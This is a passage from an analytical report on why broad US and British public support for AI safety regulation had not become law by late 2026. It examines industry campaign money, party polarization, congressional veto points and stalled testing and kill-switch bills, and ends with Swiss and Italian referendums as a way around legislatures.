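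The safety of the seat also predicts the results well for candidates who received direct gifts, without assuming that AI money helped or hurt them. In the races without super PAC spending that Tech Influence Watch lists, all eight recipients in solidly safe seats who reached the November ballot won. Two Republican incumbents in closer districts, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Mike Lawler of New York, lost.

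For the same reason, an industry's high win rate is poor evidence of its power. The cryptocurrency industry's main political spending network, Fairshake, advertised that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favoured and 10 of the 18 that were competitive, about what chance would produce. AI donors can claim a similar record by backing safe incumbents who would have won without their help.

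Donors could lose elections and still get much of what they wanted from Congress. After Fairshake helped defeat the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. Other causes contributed, including a friendly president, but members had also seen what happened to Brown. His return to the Senate in 2026, against even heavier spending, should make that kind of threat less frightening. Leading the Future had less success than Fairshake, but it still has just over $20 million, and a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI testing bill in 2027 will know that.

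The division within the industry may have helped the majority more than any of these defeats. By late June, groups that favour AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, compared with $22 million by groups that want lighter ones, according to Rogelberg. Such a split is rare, and it gives legislators who support AI rules a source of campaign money. But supporters of regulation cannot count on this help for every measure. Anthropic develops frontier models too, so it has obvious reasons to resist a halt or a strict cap on computing power. If the two networks settled their dispute over state laws by agreeing on a mild national standard, voters who wanted stricter rules would face a united industry.

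## Does party conflict block a view that both parties' voters share?

By late 2026, party conflict had not turned most Republican voters against AI regulation, but it gave leaders in both parties reasons to hold back. In October, 74% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans and 56% of independents told Navigator Research that they wanted more regulation. This kind of agreement can end before Congress acts, as it did on climate change.

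### How much do the parties' voters agree?

Democrats and Republicans agree more about what to do than about how serious the danger is. Democrats were nearly twice as likely as Republicans to call the risks very serious in a September survey, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Yet supporters of both parties favored an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs almost equally in the Program for Public Consultation's *CG Questionnaire Iowa Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), which also gives national results.

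| View (2026) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 45% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | not given | 54% | AP-NORC |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 61% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Want more regulation | 74% | 56% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| Favour an international treaty | 82% | 63% | 78% | Program for Public Consultation |
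| The most powerful AI should have an off switch | 88% | 86% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |

The last two questions are easy to agree with because they mention no drawback and no alternative. Republican support is around 60% on the two questions about regulation in general, a majority but not a supermajority. Still, few of the other Republicans are hostile to regulation. In the Annenberg survey, from June and July, 31% of Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount and only 9% thought it had done too much. A Republican legislator who voted for a testing law would therefore annoy few Republican voters.

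The parties' voters differ more when they have to choose a method. Balara reported that in the May Fox News poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. Many Republicans presumably like the idea of a treaty but prefer national rules when a pollster offers them as an alternative. A bill could fail over a disagreement like this even if both parties' voters wanted regulation.

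### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Neither party had a secure lead on AI in 2026. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described a September New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. A few days later, Rasmussen Reports found a "significant advantage" for Democrats. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), Democrats led 42% to 29%. AP-NORC found the parties almost level, at 23% to 21%, and 39% of adults said they trusted neither.

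Even Quinnipiac's 13-point lead may have little to do with AI. In the same poll, voters preferred a Democratic House to a Republican one by 12 points, so many of them were probably just naming the party they already supported. That habit showed strongly earlier in the year, when the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrats' 2024 presidential candidate, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. 73% of Democrats said yes, compared with 8% of Republicans. Majorities in both parties wanted the government to do more on the subject, but the gap between the parties on this question was still 65 points, the smallest on any of the survey's eight issues.

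### Why leaders can disagree when voters agree

A party can gain by denying its opponents a success, even a popular one. The political scientist Frances Lee argues in *Insecure Majorities* (2016) that this incentive has grown since 1980, because either party now has a realistic chance of winning Congress at most elections. Suppose a Democratic Congress could pass an AI testing law that a Republican president would sign. If voters gave the president most of the credit, the Democrats would have helped their opponents and lost a complaint to campaign on at the next election. Republicans would have a similar reason to block a law that would make the Democrats look effective.

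In an earlier book, *Beyond Ideology* (2009), Lee found that senators divided more along party lines on issues a president had taken up, including issues with little obvious connection to left or right. AI safety is such an issue, so a president who campaigned for a testing law might make that law harder to pass. However, James Curry and Lee found in *The Limits of Party* (2020) that most new laws still pass with considerable support from both parties, partly because a majority party is often too divided to pass much alone.

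Leaders can also change what their voters want. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz used repeated surveys of the same people to see whether a voter's opinion or choice of candidate changed first. He found that people seldom switched candidates to match their policy views. More often, they learned their preferred candidate's position and then adopted it. If voters treat AI this way, a leader who opposes regulation could end his own supporters' pressure for it by telling them his position.

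In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told some respondents that Trump supported a liberal version of a policy and others that he supported a conservative version. On average, Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told he held. The experiment measured answers given moments later, though, so the effect may not last.

### What happened to agreement on climate change

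In 1988 George H. W. Bush, a Republican running for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In Gallup's 1997 poll, about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. By 2021, about eight in ten Democrats and three in ten Republicans said so. Some of this gap may come from people changing parties instead of changing their minds about the climate.

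Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser recorded an early stage of the split in *The Impact of the Fall 1997 Debate about Global Warming on American Public Opinion* (2000). They surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton administration campaigned for climate action in the autumn of 1997. The public's overall view hardly changed, but Democrats and Republicans moved apart.

Republican leaders may not have been the main cause of Republican voters' scepticism about climate change. In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined decades of news coverage and found that Democrats' statements on climate were much more common than those of Republican sceptics. They concluded that Republican voters had largely been reacting against Democrats. If Democrats made AI safety a signature issue, the attention could drive Republicans away.

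The split on climate delayed legislation and made it easier to undo. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, supported a limit on greenhouse gas emissions with tradable permits. In 2009 the House passed a bill to create such a limit with only eight Republican votes, and the Senate never voted on it. Democrats passed a large package of climate subsidies in 2022 and Republicans repealed much of it in 2025, each without any votes from the other party.

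Worry about AI has begun to divide in a similar way. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Opinions of AI companies have also diverged. OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher by May 2026, according to Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026).

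So far, though, the gap in worry has come from liberals becoming more concerned, while conservatives have changed little. On climate, many Republicans became less concerned. A similar fall on AI would seriously weaken the supermajority. If Republicans are about two fifths of the public and the share of them who think government has done too little dropped from 58% to 40%, the national figure in the Annenberg survey would fall from 68% to about 61%. That is still a clear majority, but most Republican legislators would then have their voters' support in opposing a bill.

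### What party leaders said

Trump's first response to the September warnings was a signal that could cause such a fall. In posts around 14 September, he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 20 September he was calling the backlash against AI a Democratic hoax. That made a Republican voter's worry about AI sound like support for the Democrats.

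He later softened his tone, though his policy changed much less. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Still, a Republican who backs a modest safety law can now quote the president, which was hardly possible in September.

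Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made a more developed case against legislation. He said on 15 September that the industry's warnings were overstated, that companies could "self-police" and slow down if they wanted to, and that the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium. The China argument is a serious objection to a moratorium, but most voters are asking for safety standards, which need not stop development. Self-regulation may not work, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to one that does not, so each could want a slower pace and still keep going. A law binding all American companies would remove that problem among them, but not between them and Chinese developers.

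Other Republicans disagreed with Trump in public. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks of AI seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring and did not have to worry about a primary, rejected the word "hoax", but he wanted industry to lead on regulation, with Congress perhaps writing some of industry's rules into law.

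The alliance for stricter control of AI includes people who agree on little else. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both spoke in Washington on 15 September at an event called the "Pro-Human AI Assembly". Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in sponsoring a bill for federal testing of advanced AI. This range of support makes it harder to dismiss AI safety as a Democratic cause, and a Republican who distrusts Sanders may listen to Bannon. But Bannon has no vote in Congress, and none of the three senators decides what Congress votes on. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch on the day of the event.

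Democrats were not united either. Rothschild wrote that they stressed the urgency of AI but lacked a common plan. Party conflict, with one party for a bill and the other against it, therefore explains only part of Congress's inaction in 2026.

### Did Republican voters follow Trump?

Republican voters became friendlier to AI after the "hoax" posts, but the polls do not show them turning against regulation. *Views of AI and data centers*, by Cousens, Smith and Russell (2025), gives the baseline for a series of Navigator surveys that asked the same questions. The table shows net favourability, the share with a favourable view of AI minus the share with an unfavourable one.

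| Republicans | December 2025 | September 2026 | 1–5 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net favourability of AI | +17 | −1 | +15 |
| Want more regulation | 59% | not reported | 61% |

The September survey came out three days after Trump's posts of 14 September, so most of its interviews probably took place before them. The rebound of 16 points looks like the effect that Lenz's theory predicts. But opinion among all Americans also improved, from −9 to +1, according to Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), so the alarm may have been fading anyway. Sampling error could also account for much of the rebound, up to roughly 13 points if each survey included about 400 Republicans.

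People can also like AI and want it regulated. Navigator found that 57% of those who love the technology wanted more regulation. Between December and October, the party gap on regulation grew from 4 points to 13, almost entirely because Democratic support rose by 11 points. Republican support could have risen before September and fallen afterwards without these two readings showing it. AP-NORC found that 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast, but that is a single reading from after Trump's remarks, so it can't show such a change either.

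Many Republicans may not know Trump's position. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Only 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation ahead of safety, while 28% thought he put safety first and 30% were unsure. When asked for their own priority, 73% of Republicans chose safety. Although 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% were unsure. Under Lenz's theory, voters follow a leader once they know where he stands, so a longer campaign by Trump against regulation could have more effect than a few posts.

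Data centres are the best evidence that Republicans can resist Trump. He wanted AI to expand quickly, yet the share of Republicans opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 39% in February and March to 54% in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so a different mix of people is unlikely to explain the change. Residents can judge a data centre by their electricity bills, but they probably rely more on trusted politicians when judging whether a frontier model could escape control.

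### When party competition helps

Parties sometimes compete to satisfy a majority. In 1970, with public concern about pollution rising, President Nixon proposed stronger air pollution rules. Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely Democratic opponent in the next election, answered with a tougher bill that required carmakers to cut emissions by 90% within about five years. The Senate passed it 73 to 0, and Nixon signed the Clean Air Act amendments that December. In *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued that the rivalry pushed both men further than either would have chosen.

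Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, sees a similar opportunity in AI, with "real potential rewards to either party" that persuades voters it has the right approach. In late September, Quinnipiac found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. Either party could still win the public's trust on the issue. In Navigator's October survey, 44% of Americans trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy. Trust in Democrats on AI had risen from 23% in December to 32%, while trust in Republicans had slipped from 25% to 23%.

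But Nixon and Muskie both expected to gain from a law. In 2026 a candidate could win over worried voters just by disagreeing with Trump. Few people had noticed either party doing much about AI. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that only 19% of Americans thought Trump and congressional Republicans were focused on AI, and 13% thought congressional Democrats were.

Trump's acceptance of some guardrails makes it a little more likely that the parties will compete over who has the better law. From January 2027, Democrats in Congress can offer him a modest safety law and share the credit, or they can send him a strict one, which he would probably veto, and use the veto as a campaign issue in 2028. Lee's account suggests that many Democrats will prefer the veto unless voters start to blame them too for the lack of a law.

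## How many institutions must agree before a majority view becomes law?

In the United States, three institutions must agree: the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president. Congress can override a presidential veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In Britain, a government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law it wants. Yet by early December 2026, neither country had a national law requiring developers to test frontier models. In both countries, most proposals for such a law failed before lawmakers could vote on them.

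### The route through Congress

A bill usually goes first to a committee of the chamber where a member introduced it. Both chambers must then pass the same text. These are the votes needed if every member takes part:

| Step | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Committee in each chamber | Majority of the committee |
| House floor | 218 of 435 |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 |
| Senate floor | 51 of 100, or 50 and the vice president |
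| President | Signature |
| Overriding a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate |

The 60-vote step exists because senators can filibuster most bills, or prolong debate on them indefinitely. The filibuster is not in the Constitution. In *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, Mesa traces it to an 1806 rule change that removed the Senate's way to end debate by simple majority. Senators once had to keep talking to delay a bill, but now they need only object, so 41 of them can block a bill that the other 59 support.

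A few people can also stop a bill without a vote. Committee chairs decide which bills their committees take up, and the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader largely decide what reaches the floor. The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued in *Setting the Agenda* (2005) that House leaders use this power to block bills that most of their party opposes, even if a majority of the House would pass them.

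Members can bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a vote if 218 of them sign it. They did this in November 2025 to make the Justice Department release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Speaker Mike Johnson had resisted the bill for months, but once the petition had enough signatures, the House passed the bill 427 to 1, and Trump signed it the same week. So a majority in Congress can overrule its leaders on an issue that voters are angry about. That bill made one simple demand, though, while members who wanted AI rules had not settled on a single bill.

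### Whose vote decides?

Tsebelis counts the institutions that can block a change. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel identified the individual members whose votes decide what those institutions do. Suppose we rank the 100 senators from most to least supportive of AI rules. Under simple majority rule, the 51st senator would decide whether a bill passes. But a bill also needs the 60th senator's vote to end debate and, if the president vetoes it, the 67th senator's vote to override the veto.

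On the earlier 0-to-100 scale of strictness, with existing law again at 20, someone who prefers x will accept any law up to 2x − 20. If F, V and P are the strictest laws that the 60th senator, the 67th senator and the president will accept, the strictest law that can pass is:

L = min(F, max(P, V))

This assumes that the House is at least as keen as the Senate. If the 60th senator prefers 35, the president 25 and the 67th senator 22, then F is 50, P is 30 and V is 24, so the law can go no further than 30. Raising the 51st senator's preference, say from 60 to 70, would not change that limit. If the 67th senator came to prefer 30, V would rise to 40, and Congress could pass a law at 40 over the president's veto. A campaign for AI rules therefore gains most by persuading a few reluctant senators, who may come from states where its support is weakest.

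Krehbiel's model leaves out the leaders' control of the agenda, so it gives the strictest law that could pass if someone brought it to a vote.

### When 90% support was not enough

The Senate's gun background check vote of April 2013 is the best-known case of a very large majority losing to the 60-vote rule. Four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed extending background checks to sales at gun shows and online. A Quinnipiac poll that month found that 91% of voters supported checks for all gun buyers. The president also supported the proposal, but it received 54 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed.

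Fifty-five senators supported the proposal, counting the majority leader, Harry Reid, who voted no so that he could ask for another vote later. It would have passed the Senate under simple majority rule, but it would still have needed to pass the House, where Republican leaders had not promised to hold a vote.

Voters were also less united on the proposal than on the idea behind it. In Gallup's *Americans Wanted Gun Background Checks to Pass Senate* (2013), 65% said the Senate should have passed the measure and 29% agreed with its defeat. Once opponents had a particular bill to attack, support for independent AI safety standards could fall similarly, from 86% to much closer to two thirds.

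Congress did pass a gun law in 2022, after another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas. Fifteen Republican senators voted for it. The law added checks on buyers under 21 but did not require checks on all sales, so after nine years the majority got part of what it had wanted.

### What Congress did about AI

The Senate's most lopsided vote on AI regulation blocked a proposed change to the law. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reports that states that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the moratorium.

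Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill, which needs only 51 votes in the Senate. Its opponents therefore needed a majority to remove it, whereas 41 senators could have blocked it as an ordinary bill. But the margin of the vote to remove it exaggerates how strongly senators opposed it. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

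The 99 senators also didn't have to agree on what AI rules should contain. A senator who wanted to protect musicians from voice cloning could vote with one who disliked federal interference in the states. To pass a testing law, those senators would have to agree on one text, and then the House and the president would have to accept it.

Trump pursued much of the moratorium's aim without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states could also lose some of their broadband money if his officials considered their AI laws too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but he could issue this one without a vote, and Congress would probably need two thirds of each chamber to overturn it during his presidency. In June 2026 he signed another order, which set up voluntary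 government reviews of new frontier models.

Members of Congress meanwhile produced several competing proposals on AI risk:

| Sponsors | Main provisions | Progress by the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Energy Department tests of advanced AI | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Published safety plans and a three-year override of some state laws | No House floor vote |
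| Lieu and Moran | A "kill switch" and government power to order shutdowns | No House floor vote |
| Thune and Klobuchar | Not published | Talks at a standstill |
| Kennedy | A "kill switch" controlled by companies | Blocked by one senator |
| Warner | A safety board with enforceable standards | Blocked by one senator |

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, introduced in September 2025, would have required developers to give the Energy Department information about advanced systems before deploying them (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). The bill went to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired, and wtfvote.us' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists that referral as its latest action. Nearly a year later, the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote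 (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI bill in June 2026. It would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Breaking the safety rules could have cost them up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

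The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. This pre-emption clause shows how hard it is to satisfy several veto players at once. Cruz said any federal standard had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed pre-emption if the federal standard was weak, and safety groups attacked the clause as soon as the draft came out. Including the clause could win Republican support and lose Democratic support, and leaving it out could do the reverse. A stronger federal standard might keep Democrats like Cantwell, but it would give the companies less reason to want the deal.

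After the September warnings, two senators tried unanimous consent, a shortcut that lets the Senate pass a bill at once unless someone objects. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, used it on 16 September for his kill switch bill. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). Few ideas about AI had polled better than an off switch, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the bill (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI 'kill switch' bill killed by Rand Paul*).

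Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried on 29 September with a stronger bill. It would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected, saying that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, left state laws unaddressed and would make Congress legislate hastily, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

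A senator could reasonably object to passing such a bill without a hearing or any chance to amend it, especially when it did not yet have a number. But the ordinary route also depended on Cruz. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported the same day that Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar expected no committee action on their own AI safety bill before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated by the lack of agreement. Warner's attempt did at least put an objector's name on record.

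None of these bills got far enough to face the 60-vote rule. The filibuster may still have discouraged leaders from spending time on them, but the immediate obstacle was agenda control. Congress can pass AI laws when nobody with power over the agenda objects. In 2025 it criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and the Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent. That law threatened far less of the frontier developers' business than a testing law would.

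### The votes needed in 2027

Any of these bills that has not become law will expire when the new Congress takes office in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats. They had won at least 259 House seats by 2 December, with three undecided, according to Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*. If every Democrat supports an AI bill and every member votes, the numbers are:

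| Step | Democratic votes | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 259 to 262 | 218 | 0 |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 56 | 60 | 4 |
| House override of a veto | 259 to 262 | 290 | 28 to 31 |
| Senate override of a veto | 56 | 67 | 11 |

A bill that Trump would sign therefore needs votes from about one in eleven Republican senators. Overriding a veto would take a quarter of Republican senators and about one in six House Republicans. Each Democratic senator who defects adds one to the number of Republicans needed. In the House, Democrats can lose at least 41 of their own votes and still pass a bill, but every defection makes an override harder.

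Four Republicans should not be hard to find. Hawley, Kennedy, Cruz and John Thune, the Republican leader, all worked on AI safety bills in 2026, although they wanted different things. Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* reports that the political scientist Sarah Binder thinks a bill rewritten to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators are in the ideological centre. A dozen would bring the total to 68, one more than an override needs. But a bill that mild might not provoke a veto, and some Republicans who would vote for it might not vote against their own president.

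Congress has overridden only about 7% of the vetoes it had a chance to reconsider, and one of the ten in Trump's first term. That one was his veto of the annual defence bill, which members of both parties consider essential. Supporters of an AI testing law could try to attach it to the next defence bill, so that Trump would have to veto the whole bill to block it.

Trump's veto power will probably weaken any AI law even if he never uses it, because sponsors will write the law to avoid a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed this as a chance for light regulation. Voters who want independent testing with penalties might get published safety plans instead.

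Democrats could abolish the filibuster with 51 votes, but the president could still veto bills. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on 1 December, leaving him in control of the Senate's agenda, and he has not committed either way on the filibuster. Chris Van Hollen, the challenger he defeated, wanted to abolish it. *Van Hollen makes final pitch as Democrats vote on majority leader* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Van Hollen also said a majority leader should not be able to keep bipartisan bills from a vote. He had promised to advance bills requiring independent evaluation of leading AI companies, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026).

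Even so, the election changed who controls the agenda more than it changed who can veto a bill. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide what reaches the floor in both chambers. Cantwell, who has called for independent testing, would normally become chair of the Commerce Committee as its senior Democrat. If she does, an AI safety bill could get the recorded votes it never got in 2026.

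### Britain's missing AI bill

British governments face far fewer obstacles. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year, but by convention it does not block bills that carry out the governing party's manifesto promises. Courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, and the monarch's approval is a formality. In April 2025, Parliament took a single day to pass a law giving the government powers to keep a steelworks open.

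Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim in vaguer terms but did not list an AI bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that legislation would come within a year. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the legislation, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they had put it off for at least another year to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

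*How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 72% of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. That is weaker than a demand for a particular law, but it gave ministers little reason to fear that voters would object to one.

In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. But Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and disclosure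 of risks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Burnham has tied a law that his own government could pass to an agreement in the G20, which normally works by consensus among 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Any of some twenty other members, including the Trump administration, could therefore hold it up. He has a reasonable case for seeking an international agreement, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese and a British law would have limited reach. The British respondents in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also preferred international rules to national ones. But Parliament could pass a British law while the talks went on.

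This delay is consistent with Tsebelis's theory, because having few veto players makes change possible but doesn't make the government want it. The British government also controls most of the Commons' time, so a bill that ministers don't support rarely gets anywhere. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, got a bill to create an AI regulator through the House of Lords in May 2024, but it died when the prime minister called an election. He reintroduced it in March 2025. Private members' bills like his normally get only 13 Fridays of Commons time a session, and a few opponents can use up a Friday by talking. The committee that called for a bill in September can question ministers but cannot make them introduce one.

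A British majority therefore has to persuade one government, while an American majority has to persuade a House, 60 senators and usually a president. British voters can also see more easily who is responsible for any delay, but they may have to wait until August 2029, the latest date for the next general election, to vote the government out.

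## Can voters bypass the national legislature?

Voters in a few countries can overrule their government between elections. In Switzerland, 100,000 citizens can put an amendment to the federal constitution on the ballot. It takes effect if it wins a majority nationwide and in most of the cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states. In Italy, 500,000 voters can trigger a referendum to repeal all or part of a national law. Britain, Germany and the United States give citizens no such power at the national level, so Americans who want to bypass Congress have to work through cities, states and courts. The European Union lets a million citizens ask the European Commission to propose a law, but the Commission can refuse.

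A direct vote lets people decide on AI policy separately from their choice of candidate. This removes the majority's biggest handicap, which is that few people choose candidates because of AI.

### Two countries that voted against nuclear power

By 1978 Austria had finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, at a cost of about €1.4 billion in today's money. Parliament had backed the project unanimously. But in 1976 the government began a campaign to educate the public about nuclear power, which set off a national argument and then large demonstrations. On 5 November 1978 voters rejected a law that would have let the plant start up, by 50.47% to 49.53%, a margin of 30,068 votes. The reactor never ran, and in December parliament banned nuclear power.

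A poll with that result would have been a statistical tie, which any government could ignore. Some of the no votes may not have been about nuclear power, because Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents another reason to vote no. He stayed in office and won the next election. Austrians could not have called the vote themselves and got to decide only because their leaders let them.

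Italian voters stopped nuclear power twice, although no question on the first ballot mentioned closing a reactor. Citizens can only repeal laws by referendum, so in November 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, campaigners targeted three provisions that helped the industry. One let a national committee choose reactor sites when regions failed to do so, another provided payments to municipalities that accepted nuclear or coal plants, and the third let the state electricity company take part in nuclear projects abroad. Turnout was 65%, and between 72% and 81% of valid votes favoured repeal. The government could have complied by changing its rules on sites and payments, but it abandoned a nearly finished plant and had closed all the others by 1990.

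Silvio Berlusconi's government later tried to bring nuclear power back, and opponents forced another vote in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Repeal won 94% of valid votes, but the result depended on turnout, because an Italian repeal counts only if more than half of the electorate takes part. Berlusconi said he would not vote, which can be the best tactic for the losing side. If 45% of the electorate would vote for repeal and 20% against, repeal wins easily when they all vote. If the 20% stay at home, turnout falls to 45% and the result is void. This happened in the 1990 votes on two hunting laws, when 92% of valid votes were for repeal but turnout was only 43%.

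Turnout in the 2011 vote was 55%, which passed the threshold. Votes for repeal alone came to 50.7% of registered voters, so the vote would have passed the threshold even if every opponent had boycotted it. The same boycott would have defeated a less motivated majority. If two thirds of the electorate wanted a law repealed but only two thirds of those people voted, a boycott by everyone else would hold turnout to 44%, below the threshold.

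Neither vote bound later parliaments permanently. On 23 September 2026 the Senate gave final approval, by 81 to 51, to a law preparing for a return to nuclear power (Zampano, 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy*). The law authorises no reactors. The government has 12 months to write the detailed rules (Pagella Politica, 2026, *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato*). Even so, Italy has gone 36 years without a working reactor.

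### The Swiss quotas that never arrived

A Swiss initiative can create a new rule, but parliament still has to write the law that carries it out. In February 2014, 50.3% of Swiss voters approved an initiative "against mass immigration". It put annual immigration quotas into the constitution and gave the government three years to renegotiate any treaty that conflicted with them. The quotas conflicted mainly with a treaty on free movement between Switzerland and the European Union, which the EU refused to change. Ending that treaty would have ended several others on trade and transport.

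In December 2016 parliament passed a law with no quotas. It mainly required employers to notify job centres of vacancies in occupations with high unemployment, so that local jobseekers heard of them first. Swiss courts cannot strike down a federal law for breaching the constitution, so the initiative's supporters had no legal remedy.

The Swiss People's Party, which had sponsored the initiative, called this a betrayal. But when the party asked voters in September 2020 to end free movement outright, 62% said no. Parliament had apparently judged correctly what most people would give up for quotas. In 2014, people could vote for quotas without deciding whether to lose the treaties, much as a poll can ask about AI safety without mentioning what people would have to give up for it. Legislators who had to carry out a strict AI initiative could soften it for similar reasons, and they might be right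 about what voters would accept.

### Do initiatives bring policy closer to the majority?

In *Popular Control of Public Policy* (2010), Matsusaka compared policy with majority opinion on ten prominent issues across the 50 US states. Policy matched the majority 59% of the time. A match was 18 to 19 percentage points more likely in states that allow initiatives, a large difference given that a coin toss would match half the time.

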